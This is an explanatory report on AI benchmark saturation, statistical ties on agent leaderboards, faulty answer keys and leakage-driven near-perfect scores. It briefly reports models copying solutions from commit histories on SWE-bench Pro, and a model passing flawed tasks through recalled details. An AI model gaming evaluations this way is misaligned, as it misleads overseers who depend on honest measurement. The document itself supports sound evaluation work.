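S = exp(−R²)

S approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise, and approaches 0 as the gap grows. The researchers call values from 0.01 to 0.3 "low", from 0.7 to 0.9 "high", and 0.9 or more "very high". S was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

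These counts depend heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They replace the number of items, n, with its square root, so a 500-item test counts as if it had 22 items. For the pair at 95% and 93%, this raises the standard error of the difference from 1.5 to 7.1 points. If the pair were the first and fifth systems on a benchmark, S would rise from 0.17 to 0.92, and the benchmark would move from "low" to "very high" saturation.

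Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using the full n would make the largest tests seem almost impossible to saturate. Their reasoning has some merit, because the ordinary standard error accounts only for chance in the choice of items, and differences in prompts or harnesses do not disappear as a test gets longer. But the square root does not estimate that extra noise and has no other statistical basis.

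When the researchers used n in full as a sensitivity check, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The benchmarks' order from least to most saturated hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92). The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but an overseer should not quote "nearly half are saturated" as a measured fact.

The category names can also mislead. A gap becomes significant at R = 1.96, where S is only 0.02, so across most of the "low" range the first and fifth systems do not differ significantly by the study's own calculation. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 difficult expert questions, has an R of 1.23 and an S of 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues describe it as retaining strong discriminative power, although its R is below the 1.96 threshold they give as an example. Their description is right, because the first and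 fifth systems are 11.4 points apart and the study's use of the square root of n made the noise look seven times too large. With n itself, R would be 8.7.

MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, has the opposite problem. Its top five systems score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and its index is 0.92. Using the full n lowers the index to 0.14, which counts as "low", but R is only 1.40 and the gap is still not significant. An overseer who wants to know whether systems differ should use R, calculated with the full n, rather than the category.

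### What predicts saturation

Akhtar and colleagues also recorded properties that might make a benchmark saturate faster or slower.

| Property | Finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Older benchmarks are more saturated | The trend across age groups is not statistically significant |
| Number of items | Larger tests are less saturated | The number of items is part of the index |
| Secret test items | No detected benefit | Only 4 benchmarks are private |
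| Answer format | No meaningful difference between multiple-choice-style and free-form answers | The comparison is observational |
| Language | English-only tests are more saturated than multilingual ones | The English-only tests are 16 months older on average |
| Who wrote the items | Expert-written tests are less saturated at similar ages | Age differs significantly between the groups |
| Known quality problems | Tests with such problems are more saturated | They are about 21 months older on average |

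The share of benchmarks that are saturated rises from 42.9% among those released in the past 24 months to 54.5% among those older than 60 months. The average index in the three age groups is 0.51, 0.52 and 0.60. These differences are small and could be due to chance. The main evidence that age matters is a regression that considers all the properties together, in which age and test size have the most consistent associations with saturation. The regression fits the data closely, but a close fit is easier to get with many predictors and only 60 benchmarks.

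Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores converge because developers keep optimising against a fixed target, but they acknowledge that their data cannot establish this. Selection could also distort the age trend in either direction. Developers may stop reporting a benchmark once it saturates, which would remove some old, saturated tests from the sample, but they may keep using famous ones out of habit.

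The association with test size follows partly from how the index is calculated. If the scores stay the same and the test becomes 16 times as long, R doubles and S falls. Larger tests do separate systems better, so the advice to use more items is sound, but the regression adds little independent evidence for it. The researchers also calculated a version of the index that ignores test size. Repeating the regression with that version would show whether large tests have any further advantage.

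The finding about secret test items is the weakest of the main results. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated and only four were private. Even if none of the private benchmarks had saturated, a simple comparison of saturation rates would not have found a significant benefit, because a random choice of four would include no saturated ones 6.5% of the time. Comparing the index values themselves is more sensitive, but four benchmarks are still very few. Akhtar and colleagues list the value of private test sets in their presentation slides among the myths that the study refutes, but the data only support the claim that the study found no benefit.

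### The top ten on three agent leaderboards

The saturation index uses only published percentages. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) uses results for individual tasks, which allow the sharper paired comparison. It covers three leaderboards for agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues from the code-hosting site GitHub, Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains command-line tasks, and OSWorld-Verified contains tasks on a desktop computer.

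Dong and colleagues sorted the agents into tiers. They worked down the ranking from the top, starting a new tier with each agent that was significantly worse than the current tier's leader.

Chance is more likely to produce a large gap between the highest and lowest scores when many agents are compared than when only two are. Among ten equally good agents, those scores would differ by more than 1.96 standard errors about 60% of the time. To guard against this, the method shuffles the agents' names within each task many times and records the largest difference after each shuffle. It treats an observed difference as real only if it is large compared with these chance differences. In simulations with ten equal agents, the method wrongly separated them into tiers only 3% to 6% of the time.

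| Leaderboard | Tiers in the top ten | Neighbouring pairs that differ significantly |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 | None |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1 | None |
| OSWorld-Verified (7 agents with task data) | 2 | None |

On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, no two of the top ten systems differ significantly. On OSWorld-Verified, the top two agents form a separate tier, although no agent differs significantly from the one ranked just below it. The tiers are based on comparisons with the leader, and the third agent is significantly worse than the first but not than the second.

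The method can detect differences when they are large enough. On SWE-bench Verified, it has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points. In a test on ten actual entries spaced 5.7 points apart, it put each entry in its own tier. But neighbours in the current top ten are at most 1.4 points apart, and errors in the tests that grade the agents' work are larger than the typical gap.

SWE-bench Verified distinguished the top agents better two years ago. In September 2024, the top ten agents' scores spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. By September 2026, the range for the top ten was 3.6 points. Each of these agents solves between 76% and 80% of the tasks, but together they solve 91%, so each still fails some tasks that others solve. By Akhtar and colleagues' definitions, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated.

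*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) independently reached a similar conclusion. It applied McNemar's test to adjacent agents in the top thirty of SWE-bench Verified, using the results available in July 2026, and found no significant difference within any of the 29 pairs. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 issues and all failed the same 51, leaving 164 that could distinguish any of them. The median gap between adjacent agents was one issue, but the median number of issues that only one of the two solved was 61. With that many disagreements, a gap would have to reach 17 issues, or 3.4 points, to be significant.

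The same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 issues. The larger number of issues helped, as did the agents' wider spread of scores, from 0.2% to 52.6%. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair of neighbours among the leaders on the Verified set would take roughly 26,000 issues of the same kind.

### Why overseers should read tiers instead of ranks

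A ranking gives every agent a separate place, even if luck alone decided the order. When Dong and colleagues deleted a random sixth of each agent's successes on SWE-bench Verified, about 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs with different scores changed places. A buyer who required one of the "top three" agents would therefore be relying on an order that could easily have been different. Grouping agents into tiers instead shows the buyer which ones the test could not distinguish from the leader.

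One weakness of tiers is that their boundaries depend on the method. Liu and colleagues put 8 of the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified in the first tier when they did not correct for the number of comparisons, and 19 when they did. Dong and colleagues, using a later snapshot and a different test, put 23 in the first tier. The number of tiers is also uncertain. When Dong and colleagues resampled the tasks, the top 10 split into two tiers 59% of the time, although the original data gave only one. Evaluators who publish tiers should therefore publish the rule they used and show how the groups change under another reasonable rule.

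*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) instead proposes giving each system a range of plausible ranks, such as 2nd to 9th, which avoids a sharp boundary between tiers. The method requires results for every system on every task. Because ranks do not show how large the differences between systems are, the paper recommends reporting scores as well.

Systems in the same tier are not necessarily equal. A test that usually detects a gap of 6.3 points can easily miss one of 3. To establish that two systems are close enough to be interchangeable, an overseer should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and check that the confidence interval excludes a difference that large. In the example of 95% and 93%, the interval extends to 4.9 points, so an overseer could treat the systems as interchangeable if a difference of 5 points were tolerable, but not if the limit were 3.

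The scores can still help an overseer choose between tied systems. If the overseer had no view beforehand and treats the two scores as independent, the chance that the 95% system is better is about 91%. That is a good reason to choose it if the systems cost the same and a mistake would do little harm. For two neighbouring systems on SWE-bench Verified with the median gap and the median number of disagreements, the chance that the higher-scoring one is better is only about 55%, and almost any other consideration should outweigh the difference in scores.

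Systems with tied scores can still differ in cost. Six of the tied top-ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 have published records of how much text they processed. Dong and colleagues could price four of the six, and the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 across those four.

Each entry on these leaderboards combines a model and a harness, and a tier applies only to that combination. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, depending on which of nine harnesses it used. That range of almost 30 percentage points is more than three times the spread of scores among the top thirty entries. Some harnesses that did better with one model did worse with another, so an overseer cannot correct for the harness by adjusting scores by a fixed amount. A buyer who plans to use a different harness should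 test the leading models with it.

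## Wrong answer keys and the real ceiling

A significance test assumes that every pass is a right answer and every failure a wrong one, but an answer key can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. It may reject a right answer because, for example, its author made a slip or an automatic test requires a detail that the question never mentioned. When it accepts a wrong answer, the reason is usually that an automatic test checks too little. Near the top of a benchmark, either kind of error can be larger than the differences between systems' scores.

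### A 500-item test with 20 wrong keys

Suppose a test has 500 items and the answer key is wrong on 20 of them. A system that answers every item correctly is marked wrong on those 20, so it scores 96%, which is the real ceiling even though the scale runs to 100%.

A system that scores 99% has passed 495 items. Even if it solved all 480 sound ones, it must have matched at least 15 of the 20 wrong keys. If these matches were ordinary mistakes, the system would have made the same error as the item's author at least 15 times, while making few or none on the 480 sound items. It is more likely that the answers leaked, or that the system and the authors share errors, such as a misconception from the same textbooks. An overseer who uses the highest observed score as the ceiling, as Akhtar and colleagues do, would conclude that the flawless system, at 96%, still has 3 points to gain.

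Wrong keys also make good systems look more alike than they are. Suppose a 500-item benchmark has 20 wrong keys, and two systems that never match a wrong key average 95% and 95.5% over repeated runs. They fail 25 and 22.5 items on average, but 20 of those failures are due to wrong keys. On the other 480 items, they average 5 and 2.5 mistakes, which are error rates of about 1% and 0.5%. The first system is wrong twice as often as the second, but going by the published scores, it appears to be wrong only 11% more often.

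Wrong answer keys do less harm to a ranking than they appear to. Both systems fail the 20 faulty items, so those items cancel out in a paired comparison. Even without them, the test can't show which system is better. If the systems fail different sound items, the gap between them is less than one standard error, and a gap of that size would need about 2,300 sound items to become statistically significant. Wrong keys do more harm when an overseer wants to know whether a system is good enough. If the job allows one error in a hundred, both systems qualify, but the faulty items make each appear to make about five.

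### How each error weakens the evidence

Let q be the share of items a system truly gets right, r the chance that the key rejects a right answer, and a the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If these chances are the same for every item, the expected score is

score = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a

A flawless system has q = 1 and scores 1 − r, so the ceiling depends only on how often the key rejects right answers. Each point of real improvement raises the score by only 1 − r − a points, so both kinds of error shrink the differences between systems' scores.

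A failure is weaker evidence against a system when the answer key rejects some right answers. With a sound key, a 95% system fails five times as often as a 99% one, so each failure divides the odds that the system is the 99% one by five. If the key rejects 4% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the two systems fail 8.8% and 4.96% of items. Each failure then divides those odds by only 1.8, because the key causes most of the 99% system's failures.

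If the key instead accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones, the systems' measured failure rates are 2.5% and 0.5%. A failure still divides the odds by 5, but failures are half as common. Each success is also weaker evidence, so an overseer who starts at even odds needs 148 in a row to reach 20 to 1, compared with 73 under a sound key.

### Keys that reject right answers

Auditors usually look for this error among the items that strong systems fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

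The audit found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests enforced details of one particular solution. In another 26, they checked for functions that were not in the problem description, and the other 7 had various faults. One task, from the Python tool pylint, is to produce diagrams that take account of type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Another task describes one bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.

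OpenAI picked problems that were likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover 362 of the 500 problems. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too easy to pass, because it began with problems that o3 often failed.

FrontierMath had more errors than its makers expected. Epoch AI originally reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, it posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. When the corrected version came out in June, the figure was 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of 50 and removed 7. Unless the early and late reviews used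 different definitions of an error, expert reviewers missed most of the errors the first time.

The faults may have made the problems look harder than they were. Epoch AI pooled many runs of several models from 2025 and found that no run had solved 125 of 290 problems in the easier tiers. The later review found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers. The overlap between the two groups is unknown, but some of the unsolved problems may have had wrong answer keys.

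According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores on the corrected version are "higher across the board" and the models rank in a similar order. The newsletter doesn't give any model's score both before and after the correction. The closest comparison is between GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 38% on the original Tier 4, and its successor, GPT-5.5, which scored roughly 75% on the corrected one. If all 19 faulty problems were impossible to pass, the highest possible score on the original was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved about 61% of the problems it could have solved. The correction could then account for up to 23 of the 37 points between the two scores, and the change of model for the rest.

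### Why the share of faulty items does not give the ceiling

That calculation assumes that no system can pass a faulty item. On coding benchmarks, systems often do. If all 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. But the top ten agents together have solved 91% of the problems.

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly call for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 and predicted that hidden tests would check for new behaviour. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original fix or specific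 wording from the problem statement. GPT-5.2 comes close to being a real case of the hypothetical system that matched 15 wrong keys in the 500-item example.

SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, shows the same pattern on a larger scale. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

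In this audit, an automated filter first examined the instructions, tests and model attempts and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers assessed each task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. An independent check would also be useful because OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited.

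A pass rate of 80.3% means 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes must be on broken tasks. If 249 are broken, at least 105 must be. Some of the broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. The agent-assisted review found about 30 such tasks, and the engineers found about 69. Even if the best system passed all of them, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks (by the review's count) or 36 (by the engineers' count) whose tests were too strict or whose prompts were incomplete or misleading.

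Some of those passes may be good guesses, since a capable programmer can often infer an unstated convention from the surrounding code. Others may be copied. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. An overseer who subtracts the share of faulty items from 100% will therefore underestimate the real ceiling for a system that passes some of those items by guessing well or having seen the answers.

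### Real failures among the faulty items

Once scores on a benchmark level off at 90% to 95%, people often blame the remaining failures on bad labels and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They took 15 older benchmarks, drawing random samples from many of the larger ones, and gave the questions to several leading models. They then inspected by hand every question on which at least one model's answer disagreed with the key. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

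The number of faults varied widely between benchmarks. The researchers removed 27 of 300 primary-school word problems from SVAMP and corrected the answers to 3 more. They removed only 2 of 270 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU. One discarded question, from another mathematics benchmark, mentions ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end. On most of the benchmarks, faulty labels or questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures.

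The rest of the failures were real. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model got every question right. Several models were told that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and answered that "it" meant the pen rather than the coffee. Others, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first more than 85% of the time. People who dismissed the last 5% of failures as noise would have missed these mistakes. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so current systems may not make them.

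A system can get a perfect score on a cleaned benchmark, and each failure again counts fully against it. Vendrow and colleagues call such benchmarks "platinum" and use them to find the hardest kind of task that a model performs without error. This helps an overseer decide whether a system is reliable enough, because that decision depends on rare failures.

Their method finds only some of the faults, as they acknowledge. If every model agrees with a wrong key, or reads an ambiguous question as its author did, nobody inspects the item. The remaining faults are therefore in items where current systems give the same answer as the question's author, and a future system that answers such an item correctly will lose a point.

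### Keys that accept wrong answers

Auditors have to re-examine passing answers to find the wrong ones among them. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-ABS* for the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified as of December 2025. The benchmark's tests come from real software projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular fix, not to tell every correct fix from every incorrect one.

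Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests in two stages. First, a language model wrote new tests for the code that each fix affects, concentrating on lines that the existing tests never ran. Then it wrote plausible but incorrect fixes and, whenever one passed, added a test that would reject it. The researchers also used correct alternative fixes to find and loosen tests that had become too strict.

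The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 fixes that had passed, or 19.8%. They rejected at least one of these fixes on 251 of the 500 issues. The leading agent TRAE's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the new tests are right, TRAE got 189 issues wrong, and the original tests passed 83 of those wrong answers, or 44%. Two of the researchers examined 100 rejected fixes by hand and judged that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

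SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified, and agents score much lower on it, but its tests are no better. On a sample of 150 Pro tasks, stronger tests reduced pass rates by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on Verified. An overseer who moves to a harder benchmark gives scores more room to rise, but the new tests may also accept wrong solutions.

The 19.8% depends on how strict a test should be. Yu and colleagues checked their own tests by hand and rewrote those for 53 of the 500 issues because they still enforced details of the reference fix. Excluding these issues reduces the number of rejected fixes to 1,683, or 15.2%. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark, rejected only 105. This seems to be because UTBoost found few weak tests, as it strengthened the tests for only 10 issues.

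People can also disagree about what counts as a wrong fix. In one Django issue, developers wanted to change how the software passes a password to a database program. The original tests used only text passwords. The stronger tests also try other types, such as numbers, and 25 fixes fail because they don't convert the password to text. Yu and colleagues count these fixes as incorrect. But their summary of the issue doesn't mention non-text passwords, so by the standard of OpenAI's audit, the stronger tests might be checking for something the description never asked for.

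The stronger tests also do not correct the opposite error. They re-examine only fixes that passed, so a correct fix that the original tests rejected still counts as a failure. If TRAE had solved all 82 problems that OpenAI found faulty and the tests had rejected every solution, its true success rate would be 78.6%, almost exactly its original score. The two audits together do not show whether the answer key's two errors nearly cancel out for TRAE or leave its score 17 points too high.

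### What better keys did to the ranking

An answer key that wrongly rejects the same items for every system lowers all scores but may not change the ranking. This could be why the FrontierMath ranking changed little after so many corrections. Weak tests on SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, helped some agents more than others. Dong and colleagues applied the SWE-ABS results to the top 30 agents as of September 2026. The stronger tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's passes, with a median of 17.7%. The differences among agents were larger than chance would produce.

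The correction cut the top tier from 23 agents to five. If the stronger tests are sound, a buyer who previously had no statistical reason to exclude any of the 23 could now exclude 18.

Even under the stronger tests, however, no agent differed significantly from the one ranked just below it, so the corrected ranking did not reliably order adjacent agents. Among the 18 agents that left the top tier, only 1 of the 153 possible pairs differed significantly. Adjacent agents were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, while the effect of weak tests varied between agents by about 2 points.

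The corrected scores reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores. Randomly deleting passes had reversed about as many, so the new order can't be assumed to be the true one. In 11 of the 18 pairs, weak tests had inflated one agent's score significantly more than the other's, and by more than the gap between them. The original order of those pairs was therefore unreliable, but the corrected scores were too close to establish a new one.

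This weakens one of the conclusions in *SWE-ABS*. All 30 agents in that study changed rank. TRAE dropped from first to fifth, and live-SWE-agent rose from second to first. Yu and colleagues take the rise as a sign that live-SWE-agent produces more reliable fixes, but its lead over TRAE after the correction is 3.2 points, about half the gap that Dong and colleagues found the benchmark could usually detect.

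Correcting runs wrongly marked as failures would probably not settle the order either. An audit of OSWorld's desktop tasks found that about one in six failed runs should have passed. No comparable figures exist for individual agents, so Dong and colleagues simulated the effect on SWE-bench Verified. When they assumed that 5% to 25% of failures were wrong, at the same rate for every agent, no neighbouring pair separated. When they let the rate differ between agents, at most 9% of the simulations separated any pair.

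## When a near-perfect score points to a fault in the test

An answer key that accepts wrong answers makes each pass slightly weaker evidence of quality. Contamination, the presence of test items or close variants of them in a system's training data, can weaken the evidence more because it affects many items at once. It is an example of a hidden failure state, an unobserved fault in a test that makes good results likely whatever the system's quality. If such a fault is possible, a perfect score can be weaker evidence of quality than a score a few points lower.

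### The Roman pot

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) explain the effect in *Too good to be true* with an invented archaeological find. A Roman clay pot dug up in Britain is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory can test for a trace element found in British clay, but the test comes out positive in only 70% of runs on a British pot, and in 30% of runs on an Italian one.

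Now suppose that a few workshops added large amounts of the element to their clay. Their pots make up 1% of those found, half of them British and half Italian, and the test is positive 90% of the time on all of them. For these treated pots, a positive result has no bearing on origin. After n positive results in a row, Bayes' rule gives

P(British) = (0.495 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.005 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.495 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.495 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ)

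where 0.495 and 0.005 are the starting probabilities of an ordinary and a treated pot from each country.

| Positive results in a row | Chance pot is British, if no pots are treated | Chance pot is British, if 1% are treated | Chance pot is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 2% |
| 3 | 93% | 91% | 4% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 95.4% | 7% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 90% | 20% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 62% | 75% |
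| 30 | over 99.99% | 51% | 97% |

Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive results and then falls back towards 50%. Each positive result is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, times as likely from a treated pot as from an ordinary British one. A long enough run of positive results is therefore better explained by treatment, and a treated pot's results are no evidence of where it was made.

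Mixed results would be more convincing. If 14 of 20 tests were positive, the probability that the pot is British would be 99.8%, compared with 62% if all 20 were positive. An ordinary British pot should produce about 14 positives in 20 tests, and a treated pot about 18.

Gunn and colleagues also consider the case where treated pots carry some information. If 80% of them are British, confidence settles at 80% instead of 50%. If the test still works on them, but less accurately, confidence falls at first and eventually climbs back towards 100%, because even a poor test can settle the question with enough results.

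### Witnesses and prime numbers

The same calculation applies to police line-ups. Based on published experiments, Gunn and colleagues assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also suppose that the police run 1% of line-ups so badly that every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and falls to 52% after thirteen. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

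These figures assume that a biased line-up misleads all the witnesses and that witnesses are otherwise independent. The 1% is also a guess, and Gunn and colleagues suspect the true rate is higher. They point out that an ancient Jewish court had a similar rule that freed any defendant whom all the judges condemned to death.

Repeating a test cannot remove a fault that all the repetitions share. Gunn and colleagues also give the example of a program that checks whether a number is prime. Each round of the check catches a non-prime at least 75% of the time, so in theory the chance of one passing 64 rounds is at most 3 × 10⁻³⁹. But a memory error in the computer could make the program accept every number. They estimate the chance of such an error over a month at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³, and more rounds do not reduce it.

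### A benchmark that may have leaked

In a made-up example, a benchmark has 100 items. A capable system solves 95% of them and a weak one solves 80%, and the overseer thinks the system being tested is equally likely to be either. In 2% of cases the items have leaked, and then either system solves 99%.

| Score | Probability that the system is capable | Probability that the items leaked |
|---|---|---|
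| 90 | 83% | under 0.1% |
| 95 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 97 | 99.1% | 1.8% |
| 98 | 96% | 9% |
| 99 | 84% | 33% |
| 100 | 64% | 72% |

A system that scores 95 is almost certainly capable, but a score of 100 is weaker evidence of capability than a score of 90.

On a sound test, a capable system gets all 100 items right only 0.6% of the time. A system that has seen the items does so 37% of the time, about 62 times as often. Before the test, a capable system on a sound test was about 24 times as likely as a leak. After a perfect score, a leak is about 2.5 times as likely as that alternative, so the probability of a leak is 72%. The system is almost certainly capable if the items did not leak, but if they did, the score is no evidence either way and the probability that it is capable stays at 50%. The overall probability that the system is capable is therefore 0.28 × 100% + 0.72 × 50%, or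 64%.

Gunn and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a pass mark also needs an upper limit. In this example, an overseer who wants to be 99% sure that a system is capable should accept scores from 92 to 97 and investigate anything higher. Raising the pass mark to 98 would admit only scores that need investigating.

A longer test makes a perfect score more suspicious, because even a capable system is less likely to answer every item correctly. If the benchmark had 200 items and the leak covered all of them, a perfect score would make a leak 99% probable, and the probability that the system is capable would stay at 50%.

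### When the reversal disappears

The size of the effect depends on how common leaks are and how good the capable system is.

| Leak rate | Capable system's success rate | "Capable" after a score of 95 | "Capable" after a score of 100 | Leak after a score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | over 99.9% | 64% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 95% | over 99.9% | 94% | 11% |
| 0.01% | 95% | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 1% |
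| 2% | 97% | over 99.9% | 88% | 24% |
| 2% | 98% | 99.8% | 95% | 10% |
| 2% | 99% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 4% |

Making leaks rarer shrinks the reversal but hardly ever removes it. In this example, a score of 100 is stronger evidence of quality than 99 only if fewer than about one test in 390 million leaks. A weak system would almost never score 100 on a sound test, so if it does score 100, a leak is the most likely explanation, even when leaks are rare. For most decisions, though, the effect stops mattering long before leaks become that rare. At a leak rate of one in 10,000, an overseer can be more than 99% confident that a system with a perfect score is strong.

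Improving the capable system removes the reversal. Once it solves 99% of items without leaked answers, a leak is no longer more likely than skill to produce a perfect score. A higher score is then always stronger evidence of skill, as the monotone likelihood ratio property requires.

The calculation so far assumes that capable and weak systems are equally likely to benefit from a leak. If the leak rate is instead 1% for capable systems and 3% for weak ones, a perfect score lowers the overseer's probability that the system is capable from 50% to 46%, so it is evidence of a weak system as well as a faulty test.

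### Top scores from erratic performers

Even on a test with no fault, a higher score can also be a sign of lower expected ability. Denrell and Liu (2012) show in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe the model as one in which success depends on ability and on how strongly early luck reinforces itself. For example, a song may become more popular largely because it is already popular. In the model, people differ less in ability than in the strength of this reinforcement, so the top places go mainly to those whose early luck grew the most. The most able people tend to rank just below them.

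Liu and Tsay give an example from the US pop charts, using data on 8,297 acts from 1980 to 2008. Acts with a Top 20 hit reached, on average, no higher than 40th to 45th place with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position for their next single. This fits the model, although chart position is only a rough measure of talent.

What high performance implies about skill depends on how luck is distributed. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) models performance as skill plus luck. Skill is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Luck follows either a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 or a long-tailed distribution (Student's t with one degree of freedom), in which extreme values are far more common. The probability of high skill in each case is as follows.

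| Performance | Normal luck | Long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 75% | 72% |
| 3 | 92% | 67% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 55% |

If luck is long-tailed, a performance of 10 requires enormous luck from anyone, and having a skill of 1 instead of 0 barely helps.

Benchmark scores cannot go above 100, so they have no long upper tail, but a higher score can still indicate a lower average if some systems are more erratic than others. Suppose half of all systems are steady, averaging 90 across tests of the same kind with a standard deviation of 2, and the other half are erratic, averaging 85 with a standard deviation of 8. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a system that scores 93 is probably steady, and an overseer should expect it to average 88.4. A system that scores 98 is almost certainly erratic, and the overseer should expect it to average 85.0, even though the test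 worked properly in both cases.

A fresh test helps expose this kind of luck. Denrell and colleagues simulated 50 firms and repeatedly replaced the worst-performing 10%. When each firm kept the same long-tailed luck throughout, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back towards 50%, but when firms drew new luck every round, the share kept rising. Repeating a leaked test is like keeping the same luck, because the system has the same advantage each time.

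The pattern also appears in forecasting. Denrell and Fang (2010) show in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a surprise hit, can be a sign of poor judgement.

### How general the reversal is

Milgrom's condition covers every starting belief. Where it fails, an overseer with one particular belief may still avoid the problem, but no belief that confines quality to a limited range and leaves some doubt is safe from every test. For any such belief, Chambers and Healy (2011) prove in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior* that a test can generate scores in a way that has several natural properties but makes some lower score strictly better news than some higher one.

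The result applies to most benchmarks because the quality they measure has a limited range, such as a true success rate between 0% and 100%. To rule out a reversal, an overseer needs to know how the test produces its scores, including what happens when something goes wrong, because examining their own expectations is not enough. The proof shows that such tests exist, but it gives no reason to think that a particular benchmark is one of them.

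### Why a perfect score does not prove a leak

The probability of a leak in the illustration is as high as 72% partly because the overseer assumed that any system would need luck to score 100 without a leak. Suppose the overseer instead allows a 1% chance that the system is excellent and solves 99.9% of items, and divides the rest equally between "capable" and "weak". The probability of a leak after a perfect score then drops to 38%, or to 7% if the chance of an excellent system is 10%. An overseer who underestimates how good systems have become will therefore suspect leaks too often.

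Some near-perfect scores reflect real ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews a study in which Scale AI wrote new primary-school mathematics problems, called GSM1K, to match the style and difficulty of the widely used GSM8K. It reports that some leading systems did about equally well on both sets, while certain Phi and Mistral models did noticeably worse on the new one. If those leading systems had not seen the new problems before, memorised answers cannot explain much of their GSM8K scores.

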